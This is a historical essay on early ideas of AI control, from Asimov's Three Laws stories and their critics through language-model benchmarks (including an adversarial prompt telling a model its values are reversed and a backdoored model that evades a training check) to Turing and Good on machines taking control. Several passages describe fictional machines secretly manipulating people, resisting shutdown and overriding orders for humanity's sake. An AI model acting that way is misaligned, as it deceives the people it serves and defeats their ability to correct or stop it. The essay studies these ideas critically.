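Calvin's example works only if the robot changes its mind after letting go of the weight, because if it meant to kill the man all along, letting go was already an attempt to injure him. She suggests why a robot might change its mind when she says that robots resent taking orders from inferior beings and that the First Law keeps this resentment in check. That gives Asimov's robots a motive for revolt that the rest of their engineering was supposed to rule out. The missing robot gives itself away when Calvin tells all 63 robots that deadly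 rays lie between them and a person in danger. The rays are harmless infrared, which the missing robot has learned on the base to recognize, so it gets up while the others stay seated. It then attacks Calvin, and her colleagues destroy it.

In *The (Manufactured) Human in U.S. Science Fiction, 1938-1950*, a dissertation centred on *Astounding*, Kavetsky (2014) finds that people cause the conflict in the magazine's stories more often than robots and other artificial beings do. "Little Lost Robot" fits this well, and so does "Runaround", where the trouble starts with a casual order and a manufacturer's wish to protect its property. But this doesn't make the laws safer, because a safeguard has to work despite what its users do, and the people in both stories acted for ordinary reasons.

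### "That Thou Art Mindful of Him"

In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the robots have all three laws at full strength, and nobody gives them a bad order. The company that makes them wants to sell robots on Earth, where people distrust them. A robot in public will hear orders from children, fools and criminals, and it should not obey everyone equally. The company therefore builds robots that can decide which person most deserves obedience, and teaches them to judge people by character and intelligence rather than superficial features.

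Two of these robots, George Nine and George Ten, discuss the question while the company has them in storage. They reason that if quality of mind matters and appearance doesn't, a human being need not be made of flesh and blood. They conclude that they are human beings, and the most deserving ones they know. The Three Laws still bind them completely, but the laws now require them to protect and obey robots like themselves ahead of ordinary people. The Georges wait in storage while the company follows George Ten's advice to sell small, simple robot animals, which will get the public used to robots.

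By asking for better judgement, which the robots needed to be useful, the company changed how they interpret the laws. The wording stayed the same, so checking it would not reveal the change. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) and the later Zeroth Law, Asimov widened the First Law from protecting individual people to protecting humanity as a whole.

According to Ingersoll, Asimov wanted the story to be the ultimate robot story and decided that he could write it only by getting round the Three Laws and bringing back the Frankenstein plot. Indignant fans wrote to ask how he could do this after denouncing the plot for so many years. He replied that he had thought of a dramatic story and would not let his own beliefs get in the way. The Georges' reasoning is no weaker because Asimov did not offer the story as a prediction, but we cannot infer from it how likely he thought such an outcome was.

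### The critics, and a reply

In a two-part article of 1993 and 1994, Clarke treated the stories as a long thought experiment and concluded that they refute the hope Asimov began with, that a set of rules could reliably control robots. Clarke still proposed additions to the laws. One forbids a robot to help design or make another robot unless the new one will also be bound by the laws. Asimov's original three laws do not mention this case, which is how Campbell's brain-machines escaped their restrictions: they built machines to which no restriction applied.

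In "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" (1994), the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to define "harm" in terms a program could check. They thought society would reject autonomous software unless its designers had a credible way to make it safe. They proposed two kinds of constraint. One forbids the program to disturb a given condition, and the other lets the program disturb the condition as long as it restores it afterwards. For example, a program that clears disk space could delete files only if backups exist. A computer can check such constraints, but somebody has to list the conditions that matter. Weld and Etzioni also asked when a program should stop people from harming themselves, which is the hard part of the inaction clause.

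In "Beyond Asimov" (2009), the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods argued that Asimov's laws wrongly place responsibility on the robot and too little on the people who deploy it. The laws assume a robot that can make moral decisions, which real robots could not do. Murphy and Woods proposed that people must not deploy a robot unless the combined system of robot and humans meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. A robot should respond to people according to their roles and be able to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly. These rules would have dealt with the manufacturer in "Runaround" better than any law built into Speedy, though they give less guidance on what a robot should do when nobody is there to take over.

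The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued in "Asimov's 'Three Laws of Robotics' and Machine Metaethics" (2008) that the laws would make a slave of any robot intelligent enough to have moral standing. Asimov's character Powell says that the makers of the old robots gave them "good, healthy slave complexes". The bioethicist Wendell Wallach has a more practical objection, reported by Deseret News in March 2026, that applying the First Law takes a great deal of social knowledge. A robot that sees someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier has to work out whether the person is an enemy or a medic. Vinge worried instead that people would not keep to safe rules when competitors did better without them.

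Asimov's defenders can reply that he recognised the laws' ambiguity before his critics did. He wrote that he was relieved to find enough ambiguity in their sixty-one words to supply him with new stories. This is a good defence of the stories, but not of his claim in a 1981 essay that the Three Laws were the only way in which rational people could deal with robots. The stories also give little evidence of how often such rules would fail, because a story needs a failure interesting enough to fill the pages, and in most of Asimov's the engineers also have to fix it by the end.

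### Tests on language models

For decades, engineers had a simpler objection to Asimov's laws. Asked in 2009 about building them into robots, they said that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that it no longer applies. A language model takes instructions in English, so a robot that uses one can have the Three Laws in its prompt.

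This Google DeepMind team built the ASIMOV Benchmark, a set of test questions based on household and office scenes, injury reports from American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. People labelled possible actions as desirable or undesirable. The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, a set of rules and asked whether each action broke them. They tested the Three Laws alongside much longer rules that a model generated from the scenes. In an adversarial version, the prompt told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still follow its rules strictly.

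*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used the same method on fiction. A model recalled decisions made by machines in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and generated alternatives. The labelled test questions come from six works, including "Runaround" and *R.U.R.*, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all the human judges agreed. The two tests overlap because the ASIMOV Benchmark includes the science-fiction questions. The figures measure how often the model agreed with people.

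| Rules in the prompt | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversarial | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once by a model | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Generated rules with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The Three Laws do surprisingly well. On the fiction questions in normal mode, the best generated rules beat them by only half a percentage point, or one answer out of 189, even though those rules are about 309,000 characters long and the Three Laws are 370. The comparison with no rules is unfair, because without rules the researchers had to ask the model whether an action was desirable, which they admit is a vaguer question. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the change of question.

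A fairer comparison is with the single instruction to do what is best for humanity, because the researchers also tested that instruction by asking whether an action broke it. On the fiction questions, it also scored 91.0% in normal mode, but only 44.4% in adversarial mode, against 70.9% for the Three Laws. In normal mode, Asimov's laws apparently help no more than this vaguer instruction. They help more when the model has been told to reverse its values, probably because "injure" and "obey" are less open to interpretation than "best". The researchers likewise suggest that longer and more specific rules hold up better because they depend less on how the model interprets "good".

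Amending the laws had mixed results. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it may not injure a human being. The First Law also forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction, and Asimov ranked the three laws but not the two halves of the First, so his wording doesn't settle the case. The researchers had a model look for such cases and rewrite the law, here by telling the robot to minimise harm. One round of rewriting raised the score on the fiction questions from 91.0% to 95.8% in normal mode, but lowered it from 70.9% to 45.0% in adversarial mode. A more nuanced law seems to give a reader with bad intentions more ways to twist it, much as better judgement did for the Georges.

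In both tests the model only judges actions that somebody has described to it. Speedy would have passed, because he presumably knew the laws as well as Powell did. He went wrong because of how strongly the laws acted on him. A machine can likewise understand what people want and still do something else, so a further claim in *SciFi-Benchmark* goes too far. The machines in the stories made the choice that people preferred only 21.2% of the time, and the most common reason for a bad decision was that the machine misunderstood its instructions. Sermanet and colleagues infer that generally capable machines are unlikely to make such mistakes, and are therefore unlikely to turn everything into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips.

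*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with Asimov's laws and illustrates how hard such rules are to interpret with the example of GPT-4 running a lift under them. People struggle to interpret rules consistently even in routine cases, and the paper suggests that AI agents may find it harder still.

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, used the laws in training instead of in a prompt. Other researchers had found that training a language model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. Kolář trained a small model, Qwen3-4b, to cheat at coding tasks, and had a frozen copy of the model check its answers against a version of the Three Laws. Answers that failed became examples of what to avoid. A larger model then scored the trained model's replies to 24 ordinary questions. The trained model averaged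 91 out of 100 over five runs with the check and 85 without it, and its ability to cheat at coding was practically unchanged. The advantage over existing alternatives is slight, since one of them scored 90.

Kolář also replaced the Three Laws with other questions, including what Jesus would do and what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do, and this made almost no difference. The model evidently already had a sense of right and wrong that almost any moral question could bring out. Kolář's method failed on a model trained to misbehave only when it met a particular trigger. Until the trigger appeared, the model answered the ethical questions well, so the method found nothing to correct.

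## ENIAC and the early years of electronic computers, 1945 to 1956

When Asimov published the Three Laws in 1942, nobody had built an electronic general-purpose computer. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished the first one, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer (ENIAC), in the autumn of 1945. The US Army paid for it, and the War Department (1946) announced it to the public the following February as a "mathematical robot" that computed a thousand times faster than any earlier general-purpose machine.

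### ENIAC

The army wanted ENIAC to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Each table required calculating the paths of a great many shells. In *The ENIAC Story*, Weik (1961) compared three ways of calculating the path of a shell that stays in the air for 60 seconds. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours. The differential analyser, a mechanical calculator that Vannevar Bush developed after the integraph that appears in Campbell's story, needed 15 minutes. ENIAC needed 30 seconds, so it was 2,400 times as fast as a person on this problem, but only 30 times as fast as the differential analyser, which the army already had.

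ENIAC filled a room 30 by 50 feet and weighed 30 tons. Its vacuum tubes, about 18,000 of them, switched electric currents with no moving parts, and it could add two ten-digit numbers in a five-thousandth of a second. It could also compare two numbers and follow one of two courses of calculation depending on the result.

ENIAC could store only twenty ten-digit numbers, and it did not originally have a program in the modern sense. A team of six women rewired its units for each problem, using cables and switches. The War Department told reporters in *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946) that this took "a small amount of time". Weik wrote that it took weeks, including the checking, and the Computer History Museum gives many days on its *ENIAC* page. The later estimates are more believable, since the War Department was trying to impress the press.

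ENIAC's first problem would have taken a trained person a hundred years. The whole job took two weeks, but ENIAC was computing for only two hours (about 0.6%). The historian Thomas Haigh, quoted in Communications of the ACM, says that the machine finished quickly and then mostly sat idle until people were ready. Making it ten times faster would have saved less than two hours. Campbell's machines in "The Last Evolution" largely avoid this delay because they build their own apparatus and wait for a human being only when they need an idea.

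The War Department also told reporters that ENIAC "cannot do creative thinking", and that mathematicians would be needed more than ever to prepare its problems. This was true of ENIAC. Waterson's machine in "When the Atoms Failed" had the same limitation, since it worked only on problems he gave it.

### The machines before and after it

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann called Bush's differential analyser the first large computing machine. It represented numbers by the rotation of disks, so its accuracy depended on how precisely the disks turned. Von Neumann thought that such an analogue machine could easily be accurate to one part in a thousand, but that one part in a million was impossible with the technology of the time. A digital machine can improve its accuracy from one part in a hundred thousand to one in a million by handling six digits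 instead of five.

The Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History* describes three machines that came before ENIAC. Konrad Zuse finished the Z3 in Berlin in 1941. It used 2,300 telephone relays, and an air raid later destroyed it. By early 1944 the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had Colossus, which was electronic but built to break one family of German ciphers. The Harvard Mark I, also from 1944, was a room-sized calculator with relays and a fifty-foot shaft. Shustek (2016), in *Programming the ENIAC*, repeats a historian's joke that anything can be a first if you put enough adjectives before the noun. ENIAC needs two, since it was the first computer that was both electronic and general-purpose.

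Before ENIAC was finished, its engineers had seen that a better way to control such a machine was to store coded instructions in its memory for it to carry out one after another. Von Neumann described this design in June 1945, though historians still dispute whose idea it was. On 21 June 1948 an experimental machine at Manchester, nicknamed the Baby, became the first to run a program from the same electronic memory that held its data. The program had 17 instructions and took 52 minutes to find the highest proper factor of $2^{18}$, which was already known.

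That April a converted ENIAC had run a much more useful program, an 840-instruction simulation of neutrons during nuclear fission. Its instructions were set on banks of switches, which the machine could not alter. Shustek argues that ENIAC was no less a computer for this, because many modern chips also have fixed programs, but the limitation matters for a machine that is supposed to improve itself. The Baby could in principle change its own instructions. A machine with a fixed program can do the equivalent by treating some of its data as instructions, but it needs enough memory to hold them, and ENIAC had room for only twenty numbers.

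Stored-program computers spread quickly. Cambridge's EDSAC provided a regular computing service from 1949. Manufacturers delivered the Ferranti Mark I and the Univac 1 to customers in 1951, and in 1956 researchers at MIT built the TX-0, a general-purpose computer that used transistors instead of tubes. The table lists these machines alongside the main works of the four men, with years counted from 1945.

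| Year | Machine | Work | Years from ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | | Campbell, "When the Atoms Failed" and "The Metal Horde" | −15 |
| About 1931 | Differential analyser | | −14 |
| 1932 | | Campbell, "The Last Evolution" | −13 |
| 1934 | | Campbell, "Twilight" | −11 |
| 1935 | | Campbell, "The Machine" | −10 |
| 1940 | | Asimov, "Robbie" | −5 |
| 1941 | Zuse's Z3 | Asimov, "Reason" and "Liar!" | −4 |
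| 1942 | | Asimov, "Runaround" | −3 |
| 1944 | Colossus, Harvard Mark I | | −1 |
| 1945 | ENIAC | | 0 |
| 1948 | Manchester Baby | | +3 |
| 1949 | EDSAC | | +4 |
| 1950 | | Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" | +5 |
| 1951 | Ferranti Mark I, Univac 1 | | +6 |
| 1956 | TX-0 | Asimov, "The Last Question" | +11 |
| 1959 | | Good, "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata" | +14 |
| 1965 | | Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | +20 |
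| 1966 | | Vinge's first story about superhuman intelligence | +21 |
| 1985 | | Asimov, *Robots and Empire* | +40 |
| 1993 | | Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" | +48 |

### What the early dates show

Campbell's machine stories and the Three Laws came before ENIAC. Zuse's Z3 predates "Runaround", but Zuse worked in isolation in wartime Germany, and Asimov could not have known of the machine. Good and Vinge could reason from real computers. Good had worked with Colossus during the war, though its existence stayed secret until the 1970s.

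These dates show that the argument about self-improving machines doesn't depend on particular hardware. None of the steps in "The Metal Horde", from machines that build machines to a brain that poses its own problems, requires relays or vacuum tubes. Campbell had the idea before computers had proved themselves, so sceptics can't dismiss it as a generalisation from the success of computers.

But an argument that works for any hardware doesn't establish whether particular hardware satisfies its premises. Campbell had to stipulate that a calculating machine could learn to pick out the relevant facts and set itself problems, since no machine he could have seen in 1930 did either. An argument's early date is also no evidence that it is right, because people have held many mistaken beliefs for a long time.

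The dates also don't show that Campbell and Asimov foresaw the technology. The most important thing they missed was software. In their stories, a machine's mind is part of its construction, so changing the mind requires building a different brain. F-1 has to build F-2, and the company in "Little Lost Robot" has to manufacture special robots to weaken the First Law. In a stored-program computer, an improved version may be just a new list of instructions, which people can copy in moments to every machine of the same type. This makes runaway improvement easier to imagine, because it removes much of the building work. It also makes mistakes easier to correct, if the machine lets people change its program.

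They also paid little attention to learning. Kavetsky contrasts Turing, who thought of an intelligent machine as something like a child that people would have to teach, with 1940s science fiction, whose thinking machines often have fully adult minds. Asimov's Cutie argues about philosophy soon after the engineers assemble him. If a machine has to learn, its makers decide only part of what it becomes, so Asimov's picture of engineers designing and installing a safeguard is less reassuring.

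### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann ended his 1948 lecture by answering an objection that anyone might raise against Campbell's stories. It seems that a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus the apparatus to read that description and do the building. The builder should therefore be more complicated than its product, as a factory is. If this held for all machines, each generation would be simpler than the last and Campbell's stories would be impossible. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods evolution has made them more complicated.

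To show how a machine could do the same, von Neumann imagined one floating among many loose parts of about a dozen kinds. Its builder, $A$, assembles whatever an instruction describes, and its copier, $B$, duplicates any instruction without interpreting it. A controller, $C$, first makes $A$ build the new machine, then makes $B$ copy the instruction. $C$ then puts the copy into the new machine and releases the machine.

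Call these three components together $D$, and let $I_D$ be the instruction that describes $D$. The complete machine, $E$, is $D$ with this instruction inside it. When $E$ runs, it produces another $E$:

$$D + I_D \;\longrightarrow\; \text{a new } D + \text{a copy of } I_D$$

Von Neumann had the machine use the instruction twice. The builder follows it and the copier duplicates it, so the instruction only has to describe $D$. If it also had to describe itself, it would have to include a description of that description, and so on forever.

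The instruction can also describe an extra device, $F$, which the machine builds along with its offspring. If an accident alters the part that describes $F$, the offspring can still reproduce, but they make something other than $F$. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation. He concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce or even "construct higher entities".

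This answers the objection, but it doesn't establish that machines will design better machines. Von Neumann pointed out that a builder can easily make something more complicated than itself because the extra complication comes from a longer instruction, which somebody or something has to write. In his scheme, new instructions arise internally only by accident, and he noted that such accidents would usually be lethal. His machines could evolve slowly and wastefully, as animals do. Unlike Campbell's machines, they have no component that works out what to build next.

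Von Neumann came closer to Good's later idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He described a critical size above which the process "can become explosive", so that "each automaton will produce other automata which are more complex". Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* judges that this came very close to the intelligence explosion. But von Neumann was talking about complexity, and a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent. He also did not claim that each step would be quicker than the last. The lectures had little chance to influence readers before Good wrote, since they were not published as a book until 1966, as History of Information's *Proof that a Program Could Reproduce Itself* records.

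Von Neumann knew how far real machines were from the brain. He estimated that the brain has about ten billion neurons, while the computers of 1948 had a few thousand or tens of thousands of comparable parts.

### Turing expects machines to take control

Alan Turing went further in a lecture of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He was then at Manchester, and the Baby had helped draw him there, according to the University of Manchester's *How a 70-year-old 'Baby' changed the face of modern computing* (2018). Turing expected that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. Muehlhauser quotes this prediction but omits its last clause, where Turing referred his audience to Butler's *Erewhon*.

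Turing's reasons were that machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Both suggest that machines could accumulate more knowledge than any person. They are weaker reasons to expect machines to surpass humanity as a whole, because people also talk to one another and leave books behind. They provide even less support for the prediction that machines will take control. Turing connected the two predictions with a "therefore", but a machine that thinks better than we do might have no wish to govern us, or no means of doing it. *Erewhon* supplies a possible mechanism, in which people who compete with one another hand over more and more to their machines, but Turing did not develop it.

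In a BBC talk the same year, he said that even if we could keep machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should still feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not discuss whether turning off the power would work.

### "A Logic Named Joe" and "With Folded Hands"

Murray Leinster had already written a story about why people might be unable to turn off the power. "A Logic Named Joe" appeared under his real name, Will F. Jenkins, in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding*, within weeks of ENIAC's unveiling in mid-February. Stories for a March issue had to be ready well before then, so Leinster must have written it while ENIAC was still secret, not in response to it.

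In the story, every home has a "logic", a screen and keyboard connected to a shared store of information. The Computer History Museum calls the story one of the most prescient views of computers in a network. A manufacturing fault lets one logic, Joe, combine everything in the store to answer any question, and Joe disables the censorship that blocked dangerous answers. Logics everywhere begin to tell people how to rob banks or murder their wives without detection.

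In Leinster's story, the narrator, a repairman, remarks that Joe only wants to do his job well, unlike the robots in stories who decide that people are inefficient and should be replaced. His description of those robots fits the white globe in "The Last Evolution" fairly well, and it appeared in a magazine that Campbell edited. The danger in Leinster's story comes from the users, because a machine that answers every question truthfully gives the most help to people who previously lacked only the knowledge to do harm.

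The repairman begs the company to shut down the shared store, but a technician refuses because logics do the computing for every business and people have forgotten how to run a civilisation without them. Butler had made the same argument about steam power. Leinster's version is worse in one respect, because the dangerous machine is connected to the indispensable network, which nobody can turn off without turning off everything else. The story ends well only because the fault is in a single logic, which the repairman finds and unplugs.

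Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding* in July 1947. Its robots, the humanoids, have a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They carry it out so thoroughly that people may no longer drive, play rough games or handle sharp tools. If people are unhappy about this, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them content.

Muehlhauser treats this story as the first to show how complicated human values are, and how a machine can satisfy the wording of a goal in a way its makers never wanted. The humanoids are working correctly. Driving a car is dangerous, and a rule that mentions only harm gives them no reason to value the freedom to take a risk.

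Asimov's ranking of the laws would not have helped. The humanoids also have a duty to obey, but they put protection first, as Asimov's robots do. If a robot counts every risk as harm and may not stand by while people come to harm, no order can make it stop protecting them. Asimov's robots are bearable mostly because they respond to immediate dangers. Four months earlier, in "Little Lost Robot", he had shown robots rushing to rescue people from mild radiation. The humanoids protect everyone in much the same way, all the time.

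Williamson also made the mistake impossible to correct. Sledge, the inventor of the humanoids, has seen a terrible war and does not trust people with powerful machines, so he protects the Prime Directive from tampering by anyone, including himself. When he sees the result, he tries to destroy the central machine that controls the humanoids, and fails. His precaution was sensible if the rule was right, since bad people can also change any rule that good people can change, but it required him to get the rule right the first time.

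### "The Evitable Conflict" and the Zeroth Law

In "The Evitable Conflict", which *Astounding* published in June 1950, Asimov imagined machines that take control so gently that hardly anybody notices. Four enormous computers, known as the Machines, manage the economies of the world's four regions. Small errors have begun to appear, such as a steel company making too much steel and a canal falling two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, finds that people connected with the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions on purpose and wants to ban the society.

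Susan Calvin tells Byerley he is mistaken, because the Machines can predict who will ignore them and allow for it. They are causing the errors themselves, to remove their opponents from influential jobs with as little harm to anyone as possible. She says the Machines serve all of humanity, so their First Law forbids harm to humanity. Destroying them would harm humanity, so they must protect themselves. They keep this secret because knowing it would hurt our pride. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

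Asimov's robots had always protected themselves under the Third Law, which ranks below obedience, but the Machines do so under the First Law, which ranks above it. This implies, though Asimov does not say so, that the Machines should refuse an order to shut down if they believe humanity needs them. Muehlhauser credits Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* with the idea that a machine will seek to preserve itself as a means to its other goals. Asimov had a version of this idea in 1950, in machines whose only goal was to prevent harm.

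Calvin's trust in the Machines is harder to justify than her explanation of what they are doing. Machines that wanted power for its own sake would also remove their opponents quietly and give no reasons, so Byerley cannot tell from the errors which kind he has. Calvin relies on the First Law, which engineers built into the Machines. But Asimov's account of how engineers made them weakens her case. Mathematicians spent years designing a brain to help with their calculations, then used it to design a more complicated one, and so on for about ten steps. People can no longer check the result in detail, so Calvin could not know if the law had changed slightly in meaning at any of those steps. This process is the closest Asimov had come to Campbell's machines that design machines, though Asimov's mathematicians remain involved at every step.

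Asimov returned to the idea in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where the robot Daneel states it as the Zeroth Law: a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. It ranks above the First Law, so a robot may harm a person if humanity benefits. Daneel's companion Giskard acts on it by letting conspirators slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he believes people will settle the galaxy only if they have to leave home. He cannot be sure he is right, and the uncertainty destroys his brain.

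Giskard's breakdown points to the main weakness of the Zeroth Law. A robot can usually tell whether it is about to injure a person, but to tell whether it is injuring humanity, it has to compare futures centuries ahead and decide what would be good for people who disagree about that themselves. Asimov acknowledged this a year later in *Foundation and Earth*, where Daneel admits that the robots could never decide how to apply the law because humanity is an abstraction. A robot less scrupulous than Giskard could use the law to justify almost anything, since a large enough benefit to humanity would outweigh any harm to individuals.

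### "The Last Question"

"The Last Question", which Asimov published in *Science Fiction Quarterly* in November 1956, removes people from the design work altogether. Multivac is a computer so large that nobody understands all of it, and it adjusts and corrects itself because people could not do so quickly enough. Each of its distant descendants, the Universal ACs, designs and builds its successor and passes on all its data. In 2061 two drunken technicians ask Multivac whether anyone can reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe, and it replies that it has too little data for a meaningful answer. People ask the same question over trillions of years and get the same reply. When the stars and the people are gone, the last computer works out the answer and creates a new universe.

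These computers never turn against anyone, and they keep working on a human question after no humans are left to hear the answer. Asimov doesn't explain how each design passes this aim on so reliably to the next. Campbell had at least noticed that a maker might not know what its successor would want, as F-2 learns when the white globe fires at it.

Each Universal AC also spends a million years or more gathering the data to build a better one. It is odd that machines which keep getting better at design never get faster at it, unless Asimov thought the data would take that long to collect however capable the computer was.

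## How Good arrived at the intelligence explosion, 1951 to 1965

The computers in "The Last Question" take a million years or more to produce each successor. In 1951, five years before Asimov published that story, Good hinted at a much faster process in a book review. He added to the idea in a 1959 research report, a 1962 essay and a 1965 paper.

### Bletchley Park and Manchester

Good began working with machines as a codebreaker. Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, describes him as the main statistician in teams at Bletchley Park led by Turing and later by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman. To read German army and navy ciphers, the teams combined early computers with Bayesian statistics, a method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. After the war Good taught briefly at Manchester, where he made a few suggestions for the computer project, then returned to secret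 government work.

Good had seen machines help weigh evidence, a task that takes intelligence when people do it unaided. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined reasoning as logic plus probability, and a machine can calculate with both. He also recalled Newman's 1946 remark that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". At that stage the machine would supply speed and accuracy while the person supplied imagination.

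Good doubted that this division would last, partly because of chess. He had been Cambridgeshire champion in 1939, and he observed that many ideas that require imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. If much of what we call imagination is routine that we have not yet analysed, programmers may be able to give it to a machine. This doesn't prove that all imagination is unanalysed routine, but it helps explain why Good never treated imagination as uniquely human.

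### The book review of 1951

The book was *Calculating Instruments and Machines* by the physicist Douglas Hartree, and the review appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. Hartree kept an open mind about whether future machines would "think for themselves", meaning handle symbols in a useful but unpredictable way. Good (1951) replied that if they could, then machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently, given only a suitable program and some random numbers in memory. Such a machine might become "a modern oracle". He thought it would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to being his superior when it "could do its own programming".

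Good had seen the importance of software, which Campbell and Asimov missed. But he did not say what would happen after a machine crossed the threshold, and he gave no reason for setting it at the ability to write its own programs, which a machine could do badly. He dropped the subject after two sentences, remarking that such speculations did not suit the matter-of-fact style of the book.

Good later cited this page as a source for the intelligence explosion. That gives the review too much credit, because it describes the self-programming machine but not a chain of better and better machines.

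### The report of 1959: utopia or extermination

In December 1958 Good, then with the Royal Naval Scientific Service, lectured at an IBM laboratory in New York State. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). It was mainly about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell squares from circles without anyone defining a square for it. The experimenter trains it by strengthening the units that contributed to a right answer. Good was unimpressed by the results so far, and had heard that Rosenblatt considered his own latest mathematics incorrect, but he still thought the approach worth pursuing alongside ordinary programming.

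Good's definition of learning in the lecture is relevant to self-improvement. He said that an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. It may also improve the procedure by which it makes those improvements, which he called learning of type II, and there are higher types beyond that. A chess player who studies past mistakes is learning in the ordinary sense, and finding a better way to study them is learning of type II. Good did not connect this with his remarks at the end of the lecture about machines that design machines, although the definition describes the same process inside a single machine.

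At the end, Good guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. Once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to work designing a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

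*AI Risk & Opportunity* dates two ideas to this passage, the intelligence explosion and the need to give very intelligent machines goals that are friendly to people. The second idea is older, since Campbell's Sirians had already concluded in "The Metal Horde" that they must build loyalty into a thinking machine. Good explained no better than Campbell how to do this. He also called the explosion clear but gave no argument for it until 1965.

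Good argued that the change would be sudden. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", a phrase von Neumann had also used for his threshold. People would therefore go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. So he wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to produce useful results earlier, lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

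This is probably the first practical proposal for making an intelligence explosion safer, but the reasoning behind it is weak. The explosion would be sudden only if half-intelligent machines were nearly useless, and three years later Good himself wrote that machines with only a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory could be "fantastically useful".

### The essay of 1962: from a lizard to a baby Newton

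Good conceived and edited *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what he called partly-baked ideas by scientists. His own contribution on machines, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes a route to the intelligence explosion. It starts from the observation that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good reasoned that the hard part must therefore come before the human stage, and he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.

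Good attributed a lizard's inability to play draughts to its small brain. He thought that once people had a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected medicine and other pressing fields to "make giant strides every month", perhaps with human scientists in a minor role.

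Good's evolutionary argument does not support starting from a lizard. The human stage of evolution took a million years, but lizards appeared hundreds of millions of years before people, so by Good's own measure much of the work lies between the two. By 1965 he had moved the hard part to "a machine with the intelligence of an ape", which fits the million years much better.

His claim that a Newton would cost little more than an ordinary baby has better support, since a genius's brain is not much bigger than anyone else's. Good also considered whether brains above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can, which would explain why people are not cleverer. He preferred explanations that would not apply to a machine, such as that a bigger head would make a person top-heavy, or that neurons may already be as small as they can be without making their signals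 too noisy.

Good then noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one that would replace it. His answer was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In 1965 he attributed the difficulty to a science-fiction story, which he didn't name, in which a machine refuses to design its superior because it does not want to lose its job. His answer allows improvement to continue, but he didn't mention that it would leave the people in charge with a much more powerful machine that was still selfish.

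Good expected machines to communicate so much faster than human committees that several could act as one, and he thought that sooner or later there should be only one, under the control of the United Nations. Otherwise the machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to merge. Good saw this as a possible route to world government, and added "Oracles of the world unite!" But machines that could decide to merge regardless of what their governments wanted would not be under anyone's control, including that of the United Nations. *AI Risk & Opportunity* dates the idea that rival machines will lead to a single world authority to 1966, but Good had it four years earlier.

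Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below human genius. In that case, the best hope for an explosive development would be specially bred men and women, who might then work out how to remove the ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. An editorial note printed after the essay objects that some problems might take even a very intelligent machine a long time. The note's example, psychical research, now seems a poor one, but the objection is sound for any problem where progress has to wait for evidence.

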